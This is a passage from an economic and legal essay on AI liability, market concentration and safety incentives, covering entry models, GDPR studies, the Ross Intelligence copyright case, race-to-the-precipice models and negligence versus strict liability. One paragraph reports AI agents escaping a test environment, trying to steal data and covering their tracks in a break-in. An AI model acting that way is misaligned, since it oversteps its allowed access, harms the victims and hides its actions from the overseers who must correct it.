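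Legal costs also depend partly on damages, since both sides spend more on lawyers when more is at stake. But a legislature can change one without changing the other, and they have very different effects on the number of firms.

### How many firms a market can support

In the standard model of free entry, identical firms sell the same product, and each decides how much to sell given what the others are selling. Economists call this Cournot competition. The price is

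P = a − bQ

where Q is the total quantity sold, a is the price at which nobody would buy, and b is how far the price must fall to sell one more unit. Each unit costs c to supply, and each firm also pays a fixed cost F to be in the market at all. With n firms, each sells (a − c)/(b(n + 1)) units at a profit of (a − c)/(n + 1) per unit, so it earns (a − c)²/(b(n + 1)²) before fixed costs. Firms keep entering as long as those earnings cover F, which gives

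n = (a − c)/√(bF) − 1

rounded down to a whole number.

Suppose a − c is 100, b is 1 and F is 100. The market then supports 100/10 − 1 = 9 firms. If legal costs raise F to 400, it supports 100/20 − 1 = 4. If F stays at 100 but each unit sold brings expected damages of 10, c rises by 10 and the market supports 90/10 − 1 = 8.

| | Firms | HHI | Units sold | Rise in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability costs | 9 | 1,111 | 90 | – |
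| Fixed cost rises from 100 to 400 | 4 | 2,500 | 80 | 10 |
| Damages of 10 per unit | 8 | 1,250 | 80 | 10 |

Customers pay the same higher price in both cases, but the fixed cost raises the HHI well above 1,800, the threshold for high concentration, while the damages barely change it. Damages would have to exceed 40 per unit to leave only four firms. Victims receive 800 in damages, whereas under the fixed cost the four surviving firms spend an extra 1,200 on lawyers, auditors and compliance staff.

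Part of the gap arises because the extra fixed cost per firm is larger than the damages each firm would pay. With eight firms, each sells 10 units and pays 100 in damages. Adding 100 to each firm's fixed cost F instead would leave six firms and an HHI of 1,667, so a fixed cost still deters entry more than damages of the same amount per firm.

The effect of a fixed legal cost on market concentration depends on how large it is compared with the other fixed costs in the market. An extra $3 million quadruples the fixed costs of an application developer that could otherwise start with $1 million. It adds 0.3% to those of a frontier developer that spends $1 billion on training, which wouldn't change the number of firms. Fixed legal costs therefore mainly threaten competition in applications, where entry is otherwise cheap.

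The model assumes that firms are identical, so it can't show a small one failing while a large one thrives. It also assumes that they sell the same product, face no risk of a ruinous damages award and can always pay what they owe. It omits the advantage that an incumbent that has already built its compliance department would have over an entrant that hasn't.

### Privacy law and the suppliers that websites kept

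Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) offers a large real-world test. It took effect on 25 May 2018 and restricts how companies handle personal data, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue for larger companies. Because the GDPR works mainly through duties and fines, it is better evidence about compliance costs than about lawsuits.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the vendors that supply websites with advertising, hosting, visitor statistics and similar services. They loaded the home pages of more than 27,000 popular sites as a visitor in France would see them, once just before the GDPR took effect and 13 times over the next six months, and recorded which vendors each page contacted.

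A week after the deadline, the average site used 15% fewer vendors. The HHI rose 17% for all vendors, from 146 to 171, and from 348 to 436 for advertising vendors. These levels are low partly because the average site used more than 14 vendors, so even a vendor found on most sites had a small share of the total. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival, and then dropped one, kept Google 98.9% of the time. Without Google and Facebook, the HHI would have fallen slightly.

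By December 2018 the overall index was back at 146, although advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated than before. Johnson and colleagues had no control group, because the law also applied to foreign sites with European visitors. Websites had been adding vendors for years, so some of the recovery might have happened anyway.

Fixed costs probably don't explain the sudden rise in concentration, and legal uncertainty fits the pattern better. Hardly any vendors closed, and compliance costs wouldn't have disappeared within six months. The change came from the vendors' customers, who cut their own legal risk by dropping smaller vendors. They may have trusted Google to comply, or simply preferred its product. They didn't know at the time what regulators would punish, and regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020.

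Clearer rules might not have helped small vendors much, though. Johnson and colleagues found that concentration rose again around two later events, when the advertising industry revised its consent standard in 2020 and when France's regulator began enforcing its cookie rules in 2021. Both events clarified what the law required of websites, but they also made punishment seem more likely.

AI deployers could behave the same way. A hospital or bank that fears liability for a model's mistakes may choose a well-known developer over an equally safe start-up, even if nobody ever sues the start-up.

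### Apps that closed and apps that never appeared

The effect on mobile apps seems to have lasted longer. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps used to disappear each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect. The number of available apps fell by about a third.

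The apps that closed had few users and together accounted for about 3% of the market. The loss of new apps was more serious, with entry falling by 47%. In 2020 about 60,000 apps arrived each quarter, down from 200,000 before the decline. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as entry overall. Developers evidently had little idea in advance which apps would succeed, so a law that discouraged unpromising projects also prevented some popular ones.

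Janßen and colleagues estimated that the benefit to customers would eventually fall by 32% if success were completely unpredictable, and by 17.5% if it could be predicted to the limited extent their data suggest.

Kollnig and Binns, in a response published by the University of Oxford (2022), argued that Google had removed many of the missing apps itself. In December 2017 Google announced that it would take down apps that developers hadn't updated, its first such clear-out in ten years. Google's store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store had no similar drop.

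This objection is strong for the exit figures but weaker for the entry figures. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps also fell by half on Apple's store, which Google's clear-out couldn't have affected. But the decline began in 2017. Developers may have been anticipating the law, which the EU had passed in April 2016, or the app market may have been maturing.

A survey of 650 German app developers in October 2019, also by Janßen and colleagues, helps to separate fixed burdens from legal uncertainty as causes. Developers could give more than one answer. Administrative burdens troubled 85% of them and extra costs troubled 48%, and both are largely fixed. Another 36% said they didn't know enough about the details of the law, which is closer to legal uncertainty. One in seven had withdrawn an app, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one that was already built. The survey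 missed developers who had already given up.

Among developers who relied on advertising, 38% also reported lower revenue. In the model, lower revenue per user reduces a − c but does not change the fixed cost F. The 47% fall in entry therefore combines the effects of fixed costs, uncertainty and less profitable advertising, so it would overstate the effect of fixed costs alone.

Fewer entrants can also be an improvement. A new firm takes some of its customers from existing ones, so when costs are fixed, a market can attract more firms than is best overall. In the model, the combined benefit to customers and firms is 4,050 with nine firms and would be 4,400 with four at the same fixed cost. Raising the fixed cost to 400 reduces the number of firms from nine to four, but the combined benefit falls to 3,200 because each firm spends more on lawyers and auditors.

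Janßen and colleagues calculated that the app market had too many entrants before the GDPR only if the benefit to customers was less than 28% of their estimate. They couldn't rule out that there were too many, because they had little confidence in the dollar value of that estimate.

*A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation (GDPR)* (Yun, 2024) reviewed 31 studies and found that the law modestly improved privacy, while its compliance costs fell disproportionately on smaller companies. In another review, Johnson (2024) also found greater harm to smaller firms, but considered the evidence on innovation mixed.

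### Ross Intelligence

A lawsuit can impose costs like these on one company for years. Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded Ross Intelligence to build a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions, as Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) recounts in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. Ross competed mainly with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. It ran advertisements comparing the two products, and some law firms switched to Ross.

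Ross trained its system on about 25,000 memos, each pairing a legal question with passages from court opinions. The contractors who wrote the memos based thousands of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, its editors' short summaries of legal points. Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020.

In 2023 Judge Stephanos Bibas largely refused to decide Thomson Reuters's case against Ross without a trial, because the two sides disputed the facts. He revisited that decision in February 2025, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*, and ruled that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its copying wasn't fair use. By then Ross was "defunct", according to Claims Journal's *Thomson Reuters Wins AI Copyright ‘Fair Use’ Ruling Against One-Time Competitor* (2025).

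On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the ruling. It was the first American appellate decision on whether training AI can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and stressed that Ross had used the headnotes to build a direct competitor. The appeal covered only infringement, so six years into the case nobody had decided what Ross owed.

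Ross closed before any court set damages, so an award can't have caused the closure. Ross may have run out of money for lawyers, investors may have feared an eventual award, or the business may have been failing anyway. The rulings don't settle which of these mattered most.

Ross lost, so it isn't a clear case of an innocent start-up ruined by a bad claim. It could also have avoided the problem fairly cheaply. Its contractors used headnotes because they were an "easy way" to frame questions, but they could presumably have worked from the opinions instead, which nobody owns.

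But Ross could hardly have predicted how a court would rule. Judge Bibas had first thought the case needed a trial. In April 2026 the Third Circuit held that UpCodes, a website that republishes building codes, had probably made fair use of copyrighted standards, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Authors Alliance argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the judges in the Ross case misapplied the merger doctrine, under which nobody can own the wording of an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways.

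The plaintiff here was the incumbent. Most people who warn that liability hurts start-ups have other plaintiffs in mind. An incumbent that sues a new rival can gain even if it collects no damages, because the case takes up the rival's time and may frighten off its customers and investors. Lower damages would reduce the fear of losing but wouldn't shorten the case.

### Investment after the Cablevision ruling

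If legal risk discourages investors, a ruling that removes it should bring them back. *How does copyright law affect investment?* (haskelecon, 2012) describes a recorder that the American cable company Cablevision developed in 2006, which stored customers' television programmes on a remote hard drive. Copyright owners sued, and in August 2008 a federal appeals court ruled for Cablevision. The decision also mattered to cloud computing companies, which store and process customers' files on their own machines.

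Lerner (2011), in *The Impact of Copyright Policy Changes on Venture Capital Investment*, compared venture investment in American and European cloud companies before and after the ruling, using Europe as the control group because the ruling didn't apply there. He estimated that the ruling increased investment in the United States by $728 million to $1.3 billion, according to Techdirt's *Study Shows How SOPA/PIPA Will Harm Investment In Key Innovations* (2011).

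The comparison works only if American and European cloud investment would otherwise have moved in parallel. The American industry might have grown faster even if Cablevision had lost. Techdirt welcomed the findings and noted that Lerner had tried to account for other influences, but it raised a similar doubt about causation.

CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, commissioned the study. Its members included Google, Microsoft and Red Hat, according to IP-Watch's *Less Copyright Liability Seen Boosting Cloud Computing Investment* (2011). Such companies stood to gain from narrower copyright liability. The estimate may still be right, but their interest is a reason to want an independent study before relying on it.

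CCIA presented the result as evidence that legal certainty attracts investment, but the ruling also reduced liability. A ruling against Cablevision would have provided certainty too, yet investors would very likely not have responded by spending another billion dollars. The study therefore can't show whether clear rules help entrants when damages stay the same. More investment also doesn't necessarily mean less concentration, since a few companies could receive most of it.

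### The "liability cartel" and cheaper lawsuits

Andreessen Horowitz makes the entrenchment argument in its guide to AI liability, where it warns of a "liability cartel", a market left to a few incumbents because only they can afford "a barrage of court cases". A cartel normally means an agreement between competitors, which the firm doesn't allege. The firm invests in start-ups, so it profits if they face fewer lawsuits. It responds to this conflict of interest by saying that its funds last 10 to 20 years and would suffer if unsafe products turned the public against AI.

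The guide offers no data on how many start-ups litigation has closed, but its reasoning about fixed costs is sound. Many start-ups don't employ a lawyer, and a weak claim can cost nearly as much to defend as a strong one.

Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of winning $1 million, and defending it through trial would cost $2 million. The developer's expected damages are $100,000, but it would pay up to $2.1 million to settle. Halving the damages would lower that maximum by only $50,000. If a judge could dismiss the claim early, after the developer had spent $200,000 on legal fees, the developer would have little reason to settle for more than that. A strong claim for $10 million would still go ahead, so the developer would have as much reason as before to prevent the harm behind it.

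The result is similar in the entry model. With F at 400 and damages at 10 per unit, the market supports three firms and the HHI is 3,333. Abolishing the damages would raise the number of firms to four. Keeping the damages and cutting F to 100 would raise it to eight and lower the HHI to 1,250. The exact numbers depend on the example, but they illustrate how a legislature could help entrants without reducing damages.

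Several of a16z's proposals would cut fixed legal costs. Legislatures could define duties narrowly, so that developers are liable only for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and helped to cause. Judges could then reject weak claims before the expensive exchange of documents and witness statements begins. Legislatures could also borrow from anti-SLAPP laws, which protect people from lawsuits meant to silence them. These laws typically require the plaintiff to show early that the case has merit, and make a plaintiff who fails pay the defendant's legal fees.

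Other proposals in the guide would reduce liability itself. They include a presumption that users, not developers, are responsible for what they prompt a model to produce, a preference for government lawyers over private plaintiffs in cases about AI development, and caps on damages. These changes would also lower legal costs, but they would leave some victims without compensation and weaken the incentive to take care.

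Even purely procedural changes can block valid claims. A family may be unable to show why a chatbot encouraged a suicide until it has seen the developer's internal tests, so an early deadline for proof could end a good case. Developers would then pay for fewer harms, and damages in the remaining cases would have to rise to maintain deterrence. Narrow duties have the same drawback if they miss dangers that nobody foresaw when the law was passed.

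Fee rules also have to distinguish between a hopeless claim and one that merely fails. If the losing side always paid, injured people with little money might not dare to sue, and a start-up that defended itself and lost would owe the other side's legal bill as well as damages. Under that rule, Ross would have owed Thomson Reuters even more. Early dismissal wouldn't have helped Ross either, since the claim was good enough to win. An earlier appeal might have been more useful. The Third Circuit answered the case's two central legal questions less than four months after the hearing, but it received them only after the 2025 ruling, when Ross had already closed.

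## Whether fewer developers would spend more on safety

If liability drove some developers out of the market, the remaining ones might be more careful than a larger group would have been. The fourth premise of the entrenchment argument is that any resulting gain in safety would be too small to make up for the lost competition. Closing companies that skip precautions because they have little to lose would improve safety, but the effect on developers that can pay for the harm they cause is harder to predict.

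In the simplest economic model, the number of developers doesn't affect how much care each one takes. *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2016) explains that a company taking care x pays c(x) to supply each unit, and each unit causes expected harm h(x). If the company has to pay for the harm, it chooses x to minimise c(x) + h(x). This sum doesn't depend on how many units the company sells, so a monopolist and a small competitor choose the same level of care.

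This result holds only if precautions cost the same per customer at any scale and harm grows in proportion to sales. Neither is a safe assumption for AI, because safety research is largely a fixed cost and one flaw can affect every user of a model at once.

### Sharing the cost of safety research

Suppose a market has 100 million users, and a $30 million research programme would prevent $1 of expected harm to each of them. A monopolist that pays for the harm would save $100 million in damages, so it would do the research. Five equal developers sharing the market would each save only $20 million, so none would do it. Daughety and Reinganum get the same result in a model where companies invest in safety before they start selling. Each additional company lowers the safety level that every company chooses.

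Competition can also increase safety spending, because a safer product can win customers. If the research would also bring a developer two million users from its rivals, at a profit of $10 each, it would be worth about $40 million to the developer, which would do it. If all five developers did it, none would keep the extra customers, and together they would have spent $150 million to prevent $100 million of harm. Daughety and Reinganum find that when there are more than two companies and their products are similar enough, competition can produce more safety spending than is best for society.

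Competition improves safety only if customers can judge how safe a product is and would bear some of the harm themselves. A parent, for example, can compare the parental controls on two chatbots. A business choosing a coding model has much less reason to care whether the same model would help a stranger attack a power grid, so competition does little to prevent that kind of harm.

Developers can benefit from each other's safety research without paying for it, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives this as another reason they do too little of it. A monopolist would keep the whole benefit, but five developers could split the $30 million programme and remain competitors, each paying $6 million to save $20 million.

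### Reputation and future profits

A developer that expects large profits has more to lose from a scandal. Suppose skipping a safety test saves $2 per user but creates a 10% chance of a scandal that drives away every user. If the developer expects $30 of future profit from each user, skipping the test costs it $3 per user on average, so it runs the test. If competition has cut the expected profit to $10, the average loss is only $1, so the developer skips the test. The number of users doesn't affect the decision, because it multiplies the saving and the loss equally.

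But reputation only discourages a developer from skipping the test if customers can leave. If the developer with $30 of profit per user is a monopolist, and only a fifth of its customers would give up AI altogether after a scandal, skipping the test costs it $0.60 per user, so it also skips the test. Reputation therefore protects customers best when a developer earns good profits but still has rivals.

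A scandal may also hurt developers that had nothing to do with it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* compares this to the damage the Three Mile Island accident did to the nuclear industry. Daughety and Reinganum describe a model in which customers know only the average safety of an industry's products. Each company then spends too little on safety because its rivals share the benefit. A monopolist would avoid this problem, but strict liability also reduces it because each company pays for its own accidents.

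### The race to build the most powerful system

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's system succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

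A team's payoff is 1 if its own system succeeds, 0 after any disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. The number e, which the paper calls enmity, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team gives up a small amount of safety, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

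s = μ/(en)

with s limited to 1. The paper also gives formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With e at 0.5, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
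| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

A higher μ means that capability matters more to winning, relative to cutting corners on safety. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

The model is a reason to want fewer frontier developers, but not fewer developers in general. Start-ups that build applications aren't in this race, so closing one leaves n unchanged. Lowering enmity is another remedy, since halving e in the formula for s has the same effect as halving n. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could lower it by sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims.

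Liability isn't part of the model, but it is easy to add. If a team that causes a disaster must pay damages d, the same reasoning gives

s = [μ(1 + d)/n + d]/(e + d)

With five teams, μ at 1 and e at 0.5, damages equal to the value of a success (d = 1) cut the chance of disaster from 60% to about 7%. Liability could therefore reduce the risk much as having fewer competitors would, but only if the winner could pay the damages, which it probably couldn't after a real catastrophe.

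The model also assumes a single prize, whereas Anthropic overtook OpenAI in spending by businesses and both still have many customers. Developers may nevertheless behave as if one of them will win nearly the whole market. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025), an opinion paper written largely by staff of the AI company Martian, argues that this expectation gives frontier companies a reason to play down risks and release models sooner. The paper offers little evidence on safety spending, but its argument fits the race model, because the prospect of a monopoly makes losing worse and so raises e. Developers could therefore be reckless while competing for a monopoly, even if the winner might be cautious once it had one.

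### Mistakes a monopolist can make

Even without a race, a monopolist may choose the wrong level of safety. Spence argued in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975) that prices reflect the value of quality to customers who are only just willing to buy, but not its value to everyone else.

Suppose ten million people would each pay $20 for an AI product. Extra testing would cost $5 per user. One million professionals value the testing at $50 each, and the other nine million value it at $2 each. The testing is worth $68 million in total and costs $50 million, so it is worthwhile. But a monopolist that charges everyone the same price can add only $2 before it loses most of its customers. Its revenue would rise by $20 million and its costs by $50 million, so it would skip the testing.

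A developer can also provide too much quality, if the customers closest to leaving care about it more than the average customer does. In the example, a rival could help by selling a safer version to the professionals, if there were enough of them to cover its fixed costs. Liability could help even without a rival. If the values in the example reflect the harm that testing would prevent, a developer that had to compensate its users would save $68 million in damages by spending $50 million on testing.

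A monopoly also exposes every customer to the same flaws. This raises the average harm only if a failure hurts each user more when it affects more users. A hospital that loses its AI system, for example, can cope more easily if other hospitals still have theirs. Daughety and Reinganum consider a case where the harm from each company's product grows with the square of its sales. At the same level of care, one company selling ten units then causes five times as much harm as five companies selling two each. But smaller sellers take less care, which offsets part of this difference.

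The advantage disappears if the same hazard builds up across all the products, as mercury does in someone who eats several kinds of fish. Applications built on one model may be closer to that case because they can all inherit its flaws, so having many application developers may give little protection.

### How the best liability rule changes with competition

Market power also affects which liability rule works best. In *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power*, Polinsky and Rogerson (1983) studied products whose buyers underestimate the risk. They found that strict liability is best if sellers have no market power, negligence is better if their market power is large enough, and no liability may be better still if their market power is even larger.

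For example, suppose Q units sell at a price of 100 − Q if buyers expect no uncompensated harm. Each unit costs 20 to supply with proper care and still causes 20 of expected harm, but buyers think the harm is only 10. Under strict liability, the harm adds 20 to sellers' costs. Under negligence, it falls on buyers, who will pay only 10 less. The table shows how many units are sold and the net benefit to society, which is highest at 60 units.

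| Rule | Units, many competitors | Net benefit | Units, monopoly | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 60 | 1,800 | 30 | 1,350 |
| Negligence | 70 | 1,750 | 35 | 1,488 |

Under a negligence rule, buyers in a competitive market buy too much. A monopolist's high price leads it to sell too little, so the buyers' mistake partly offsets the shortfall. With no liability, companies take too little care, but their costs fall and they sell even more. If the monopoly is severe enough, the extra sales may be worth the reduced care.

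In the example, sellers take the same care in both markets under both rules, and only the number of units changes, so this result does not mean that monopolies are safer. It also depends on the harm falling on customers. If an AI system injures other people, extra sales injure more of them, and nothing is gained by hiding that harm from buyers. So market power may weaken the case for strict liability when a chatbot harms its own users, but not when someone uses a model to attack a third party.

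In *Competition, Product Safety, and Product Liability*, Chen and Hua (2017) also considered companies' reputations and customers' own precautions. Full compensation can make customers careless, as when a user stops checking an AI's answers because they expect the developer to pay for every error. Chen and Hua found that making companies pay for only part of the harm can be enough to get them to invest adequately in safety, if they also care about their reputation.

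How much liability companies should face depends on how they compete. If their products become more alike, prices fall and a good reputation is worth less, so liability should rise to replace the lost incentive to invest in safety. More competitors also make a reputation less valuable, but the gain from cutting back on safety can rise or fall, so the best level of liability may go up or down as companies enter or leave. A legislature therefore can't assume that companies in a concentrated market need less liability just because they have more to lose.

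### Comparisons of developers' safety practices

Evidence from AI developers is limited to comparisons of what they do and disclose. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, with a maximum score of 4.3. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose and sorted them into three groups. The table covers the nine developers in the safety index.

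| Developer | Safety score, July 2026 | Grade | Transparency group, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Middle |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Middle |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Middle |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Middle |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | Not scored |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | Middle |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | Bottom |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | Middle |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Bottom |

The three developers that receive the most spending from businesses have the best safety scores, as one would expect if large sellers invest more in safety. But Alibaba, part of one of the world's largest technology companies, barely passed, and Anthropic scored higher than the much richer Google.

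Size looks even less important for transparency. The top group, IBM and two much smaller companies, Writer and AI21 Labs, averaged 78 out of 100, while the middle group averaged 36. The top three all sell mainly to businesses, which may demand more information than consumers do. Wan and colleagues think the scores mostly reflect how much each company prioritizes transparency. A company can be open about poor safety practices, so the index is only indirect evidence about safety.

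How developers release their models may also matter. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported that open-weight models did worst in a comparison of how models behave as autonomous agents. Both large and small companies publish open-weight models.

Larger companies may also score better because they publish more. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined only developers' formal safety policies, partly to avoid this bias. The Future of Life Institute used a wider range of public documents and a survey of the companies. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of size, because the companies also differ in their customers, countries and leaders. Careful developers may also grow larger because customers prefer them.

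According to the Future of Life Institute's safety index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development at certain danger points, and some had made pausing depend on what competitors do. Three of those four companies receive nearly all business spending on models in Menlo Ventures' figures, so the leaders of even a highly concentrated market evidently still worry about their rivals.

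## Fault, strict liability and which company pays

A developer that can pay its debts will take an obvious precaution under either negligence or strict liability, provided courts can tell whether it was careful. Strict liability also makes the developer pay for the harm that good precautions fail to prevent, while negligence leaves that harm with the victims. In the running example, that harm averages $2 million a year after the developer takes the $5 million precaution.

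### How the two rules treat small developers

Under negligence, the precaution is financially worthwhile for any developer with at least $50 million to lose, compared with the earlier threshold of $62.5 million under strict liability. A developer with $55 million would therefore take the precaution under negligence but not under strict liability.

| Developer's assets | Rule | Takes precaution | Expected harm | Expected damages paid | Harm left with victims |
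|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20m | Either | No | $10m | $2m | $8m |
| $55m | Strict liability | No | $10m | $5.5m | $4.5m |
| $55m | Negligence | Yes | $2m | None | $2m |
| $200m | Strict liability | Yes | $2m | $2m | None |
| $200m | Negligence | Yes | $2m | None | $2m |

Victims of the $55 million developer do better under negligence, even though they receive no compensation, because they suffer far fewer accidents, while victims of the $200 million developer do better under strict liability.

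This advantage of negligence shrinks if victims cannot always prove carelessness. If they can prove it in a share g of cases, the threshold rises to $50 million divided by g. The threshold is $100 million when g is 50%, and it equals the strict liability threshold when g is 80%. So if careless developers escape liability in more than one case in five, negligence gives fewer small developers a reason to take care than strict liability does.

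Proof may well be that difficult in AI cases. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in, escaping a test environment, trying to steal data and covering their tracks. Under strict liability, Hugging Face would have to show that the agents caused its losses. Under negligence, it would also have to show that a reasonable developer would have contained them, and OpenAI would hold most of the evidence for that.

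Negligence also gives no reward for safety work that a court wouldn't think to demand. Suppose $500,000 of research would cut the remaining risk from 2% to 1%, preventing $1 million of expected harm. A developer with $200 million would do the research under strict liability. Under negligence it already owes nothing, so the research wouldn't save it any money. A court could insist on the research only if the victim's lawyers knew it was possible and could estimate what it would achieve. This is a serious weakness at the frontier, where nobody yet knows which precautions work best.

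Whether negligence or strict liability leaves more firms in the market depends on legal costs. In the entry model used earlier, strict liability damages of 10 per unit reduced the market from nine firms to eight. Negligence would spare careful firms those damages, but disputes over what counts as reasonable care require expert witnesses and internal documents. If these disputes added more than about 23 to each firm's fixed cost of 100, the market would support at most seven firms, fewer than under strict liability. Negligence therefore helps entrants when the standard of care is clear enough to keep legal costs low.

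### A defence of negligence

Most legal scholars writing about AI have favored liability rules other than negligence. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main rule for foundation models, the general-purpose models that most AI products now run on.

Part of the defence is that negligence takes more account of benefits to people other than the developer. The careful developer that withdrew its product rather than lose $1 million would make $1 million under negligence and keep selling it. Society gains $3 million from keeping the product if it brings outsiders $4 million of benefits, and loses $1 million if it brings them none. The argument therefore depends on evidence of wider benefits, which courts would find hard to measure.

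Ramakrishnan also finds gaps in the alternatives. Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective goods, and some courts have begun to apply it to AI. In the Garcia case against Character.AI, the judge held that the chatbot app could count as a product and let the claims over its design proceed, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. But product liability fits poorly when a developer publishes a model free of charge or runs it only inside the company, because nobody has bought it, as was true of the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

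Vicarious liability, which makes employers pay for their employees' wrongs, is another option. A court would treat an AI agent like an employee and ask whether it had acted carelessly. It isn't obvious whether the court should judge the agent by the standard of a careful person or of other AI systems, which Ramakrishnan calls a baseline problem.

Ramakrishnan would change negligence law in two ways. Courts would let people recover for financial or emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. They would also let a case go to a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model does something close to a crime or plainly fails to perform as safely as people were entitled to expect. This second change would raise g in the formula above. It would also make it harder for a start-up to end a case before trial, and a trial takes a larger share of a small company's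 money.

Ramakrishnan writes that developers know more than anyone about the risks of their models, but the threat of lawsuits discourages them from investigating those risks or disclosing what they find. No version of liability fixes this problem, and Ramakrishnan concludes that governments also need to regulate frontier development before harm occurs.

The Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group that publishes the safety index discussed earlier, takes the opposite view on frontier developers. Its model bill, set out in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would make them strictly liable for catastrophic harm, as the law already does for blasting and other abnormally dangerous activities. Start-ups that build applications would largely escape the rule. According to the bill's summary, a single failure could cause more harm than any victim, deployer or insurer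 could absorb. But the developer probably couldn't absorb it either, so even strict liability would deter it too little.

### Developer, deployer or user

An AI system's behaviour depends on both the company that trained it and the person who gives it instructions. American law hasn't settled how to divide responsibility between them, a point Ben Hayum of the think tank Center for a New American Security made to Eastland (2026) in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. This uncertainty matters more now that the Trump administration has endorsed lawsuits under existing law as an alternative to new safety rules.

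De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) model this choice in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*. A professional such as a doctor must choose between a safe option and a risky one that sometimes harms the patient. An AI system advises on whether the risky option is safe this time. The advice is reliable with probability ρ. Otherwise the system is hallucinating and its answer is right half the time, so the advice is right with probability (1 + ρ)/2 overall. The doctor can pay to check the advice, and the developer can spend money to raise ρ, but the doctor can't see how much the developer spends.

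If q is the probability that the risky option would cause harm, and the system approves it, the probability that it is in fact safe is

(1 + ρ)(1 − q) / [(1 + ρ)(1 − q) + (1 − ρ)q]

Suppose an operation would harm one patient in five, the harm would be $1 million, and the operation would bring a benefit of $100,000 whether or not it succeeded. Without AI, the doctor should choose the safe treatment, because the expected harm from operating is $200,000, which exceeds the benefit. If ρ is 80% and the system approves the operation, the risk of harm falls from 20% to 2.7%, and operating makes sense.

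Checking can still be worthwhile. About 13.5% of approvals at this level of accuracy come from hallucinations. If a check always catches them, the doctor can go back to the safe treatment and avoid a net loss of $100,000 each time, so each check is worth about $13,500 on average. At 98% accuracy, only about 1.3% of approvals are hallucinations, and a check is worth about $1,300. A $5,000 check is therefore worthwhile only with the less accurate system.

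A doctor who has to pay for the harm will make these choices correctly, while one with neither liability nor a reputation at stake won't check at all. But the developer will spend on accuracy only if it is liable, because customers can't see the spending and so won't pay extra for it. De Chiara and colleagues find that making the professional liable is better only when getting people to check is critical. Once the technology is accurate enough not to need checks, the developer should pay, so the best rule can change as AI improves.

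They also find that a doctor who cares about reputation may use AI less when the developer is liable, because the doctor expects to skip checking its advice and fears the embarrassment of a bad outcome. People who get better at catching errors can also make the system less accurate, presumably because the developer leaves more of the work to them. A hybrid rule, under which professionals escape liability only if they checked the advice, leaves even fewer cases where the professional alone should pay, but a court would need evidence of what each professional had checked.

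The model has one developer and doesn't cover small rivals. It also assumes that whoever is liable can pay. De Chiara and colleagues cite 2005 work by Hay and Spier that relaxes this assumption. Making users alone liable works well when they have enough money and can see how safe a product is, but when they can't pay in full, it may be better to make the manufacturer pay the shortfall.

### When one defendant can't pay

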